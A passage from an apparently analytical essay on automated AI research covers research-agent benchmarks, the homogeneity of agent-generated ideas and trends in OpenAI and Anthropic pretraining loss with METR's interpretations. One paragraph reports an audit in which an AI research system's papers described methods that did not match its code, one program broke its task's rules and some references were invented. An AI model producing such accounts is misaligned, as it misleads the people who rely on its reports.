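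*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) introduces ResearchArena, in which agents take projects from the first idea to a finished paper. It concludes that the Stanford reviewer can't be trusted on its own either, and supplements it with reviews that take the underlying work into account and with inspection by people. It also concludes that compute is not the bottleneck, which fits what happened in InnovationEval.

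ScientistTwo's own audit shows why reading the paper alone is not enough. Before correction, 11 of 50 papers described a method that didn't match the code, one program broke the rules of its task, and 19 of 1,840 references were invented. After the system corrected these faults, the audit found none in the remaining 49 papers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports some further support from nine human reviewers, who read 33 of the papers and rated them on a par with accepted human work.

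### When agents propose the ideas

Earlier systems that aimed to automate research from end to end have a much weaker record. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, which produced the first AI-written paper to pass peer review at a major machine-learning workshop. Workshops have lower standards than the main conferences, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that the system doesn't consistently meet even workshop standards.

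*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared ideas from AI research agents with what people went on to publish from the same starting literature. Although the instructions asked for ideas that were novel, important or unlike earlier work, the agents' ideas were more alike than the human ones and closer to the papers they started from. They also matched later research directions less well and had lower estimated scientific impact. The paper concludes that current agents are better suited to elaborating on existing work than to exploring.

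The comparison is a little unfair to the agents. Authors and reviewers have already screened the published research, while an agent's ideas may not have had either check. The human papers also come from many people with different training, whereas a thousand ideas from one language model are more like a thousand ideas from one person. Athanor's four agents, all copies of one model, converged in the same way. Using several different models might widen the range of ideas, as might testing the ideas in experiments before choosing among them.

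Staying close to earlier work is fine if the results are good. In the speedrun, for example, published ideas account for most of the progress. Closeness matters more when agents choose the search space, because an agent whose ideas stay near its starting papers will probably also choose questions and measures near those papers, even when nobody tells it to.

### Thirteen models and a bend in the curve

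These experiments are small compared with those inside the leading companies, which publish few of their results. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, reports the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out collection of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss is a model's average error at predicting text before any post-training, and it is closely related to the score in Karpathy's loop.

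According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a recent model with about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures are in nats, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 40% with GPT-4 to 47% with the recent model.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis from METR, fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier pace and less than five months at the later one. The ratio depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four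 to ten.

The ratio is so high partly because the earlier line is so flat. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI improved its models mainly through post-training. If the loss had fallen twice as fast in those years, the ratio would be about 3.5, even if nothing about 2026 had changed.

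A change of tokenizer may also have flattened the early line by hiding some progress in 2024. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for the larger vocabulary OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. As with the two vocabularies in Parameter Golf, a larger vocabulary would raise the loss per token even if the model were no worse. This can't explain the fall during 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. OpenAI also acknowledges that the amount of held-out text is small.

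### How much of it came from automated experiments

A curve of loss against date does not show why the loss fell. OpenAI's record and METR's slopes are compatible with automated experiments having contributed a lot or almost nothing.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a simpler explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, in about March 2026, it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. On this account people did the research at an ordinary pace, and the results arrived all at once, followed by several increases in scale.

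The timing supports gw's view of the first part of the drop. Outside estimates cited by gw say the largest training runs usually take three to four months, so a model finished in March must have started training around the end of 2025. The public agents of early 2026 could only tie with TPE on a small training program. OpenAI may have had better agents internally, but it seems unlikely that they designed most of that model. They could have contributed much more to the models that followed, so both explanations could be partly right.

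Anthropic's own loss curve, published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), points to a milder acceleration. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. The two curves use different test data, so their levels can't be compared.

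A faster fall in loss doesn't necessarily mean faster progress overall. Two broader indices of what models can do, from Epoch AI and METR, show no change in trend at the same point. Kaplan's explanation, according to Techkoll, is that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved models but hardly changed their loss.

METR's separate assessment of Anthropic comes closer to a figure for AI's contribution. Davidson reports that progress there has become roughly twice as fast, that METR guesses AI is the main reason, and that growth in training compute did not speed up. If a speed-up by a factor $s$ came entirely from AI, the share of current progress that depends on AI would be

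$$1 - \frac{1}{s},$$

which is half for $s = 2$. That is an upper limit for automated experiments, because it includes every other use of AI, above all writing code. Davidson says the cause might be better coding help rather than better research. METR also thinks that other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but the published version leaves out the details.

Pachocki nevertheless expects much more. OpenAI's models have produced a sudden run of results in mathematics, and Pachocki suggests in a post that a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. The comparison is encouraging in that pretraining has a clear score, but its advances are harder to verify. A computer can check a finished proof without any new experiment. A new training method may work in small runs and fail in larger ones, so it has to be tested in a large run that takes months,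 unless small runs predict the outcome well. Kaplan considers loss a good tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. That should help with changes whose benefits grow smoothly, but less with methods that work only at scales nobody has tried.
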